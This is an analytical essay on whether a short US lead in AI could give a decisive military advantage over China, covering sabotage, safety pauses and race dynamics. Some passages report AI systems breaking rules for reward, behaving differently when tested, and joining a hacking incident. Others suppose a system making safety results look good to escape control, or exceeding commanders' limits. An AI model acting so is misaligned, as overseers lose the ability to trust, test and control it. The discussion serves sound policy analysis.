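If the leader's AI is much better at hacking, the leader could extend its lead by sabotaging Chinese training runs and data centres. This would be far easier than disabling the whole Chinese military, and setting Chinese AI back by a year would turn a six-month lead into an 18-month one. Sabotage may be the most plausible way for a short lead to become decisive, and Aschenbrenner's footnote about disabling enemy data centres implies that both sides would think of it.

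But China would probably notice if most of its AI projects failed at once. It might respond by attacking American data centres, which are also vulnerable, and it could restart from copies of its models stored offline. In the attack model, American sabotage would raise China's estimate of the chance of American domination, because a country that only wanted to stay ahead for a while would have less reason to sabotage its rival.

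### Spending the same months twice

Aschenbrenner argues that the leader may also need its lead so that researchers can slow down at a critical moment in the intelligence explosion and make sure they can trust and control their AI. He gives a delay of six months as an example. The country could instead keep going but use much of its computing power for safety research.

A country with a lead of two or three years could accept such a delay and stay ahead, but one with a lead of only months could not. The table assumes that weapons research runs at ten times its normal pace once the AI is ready, that this speedup also has to wait until the AI is safe, and that China does not pause.

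| Lead | Time left after a six-month delay | Gap in weapons technology without the delay | Gap after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none | 4.5 years | none |
| 9 months | 3 months | 6.75 years | 2.25 years |
| 1 year | 6 months | 9 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 years | 18 months | 18 years | 13.5 years |
| 3 years | 30 months | 27 years | 22.5 years |

The loss might be smaller in practice. An older model that the researchers already trusted could keep working on weapons during the delay. Automated researchers might also do six months of safety work in a few weeks, just as they speed up other research. But people would still have to decide whether to believe the results, and a system with the goal of escaping control would have an incentive to make them look good.

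This problem is one reason Aschenbrenner doesn't want the United States to rely on a two-month lead. The country behind may also be less careful than the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which the leading country may pause while it is ahead, but the country behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. If the lead is only a few months, a careless rival could overtake the leader during a pause.

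Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government could decide to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will choose the 10% risk. By comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

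### Would the leader control its AI?

An AI that can defeat another country's armed forces is an advantage only if it does what its owners want. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage is most likely when AI is hardest to control. AI would have to improve extremely quickly to get ahead of every rival, which would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling it. And if it could overpower a superpower's military, it could presumably do the same to the country that built it.

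Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a reward in training or testing. Their evidence includes investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents were involved in hacking the AI company Hugging Face. They also note that the best models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. A model that obeyed every order in an exercise might therefore disobey some in a war.

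None of this shows that a superintelligence would turn against its owners, but smaller failures could ruin a military plan. Suppose commanders tell an AI to disable Chinese coastal radars but leave nuclear command systems alone. If the AI attacks the radars through a network that also carries nuclear orders because that route is quickest, China may think an attack on its nuclear deterrent has begun.

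The United States could reduce such risks by keeping people involved in every important decision and testing its systems for longer, but both measures would use up part of a short lead.

### Would the leader be willing to use it?

A decisive advantage also requires a government willing to threaten or attack. The United States held back during its nuclear monopoly, though it had four years to reconsider. With a lead of a few months, a president would have to decide quickly whether to use weapons untested in war to coerce a nuclear power that might not have attacked anyone.

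Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumes too much. He seems to assume that the United States would reach superintelligence without China starting a war, and would then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They also doubt that Washington would give a safety agreement the priority he expects, since the Trump administration has talked of dominating AI but shown little concern about controlling superintelligence.

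Secret weapons are hard to use as threats. If the president told Beijing that American hackers could switch off its radars, Chinese engineers would start disconnecting the radars and looking for the flaw. If the president gave no details, Beijing might not believe the threat. This is less of a problem with drones and missiles, because a country can show them off without making them useless, but it has to build them first.

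A U.S. president might well let the advantage expire unused. Chinese leaders would have no reliable way of knowing that beforehand, so they might attack to prevent a threat that the United States was never going to make.
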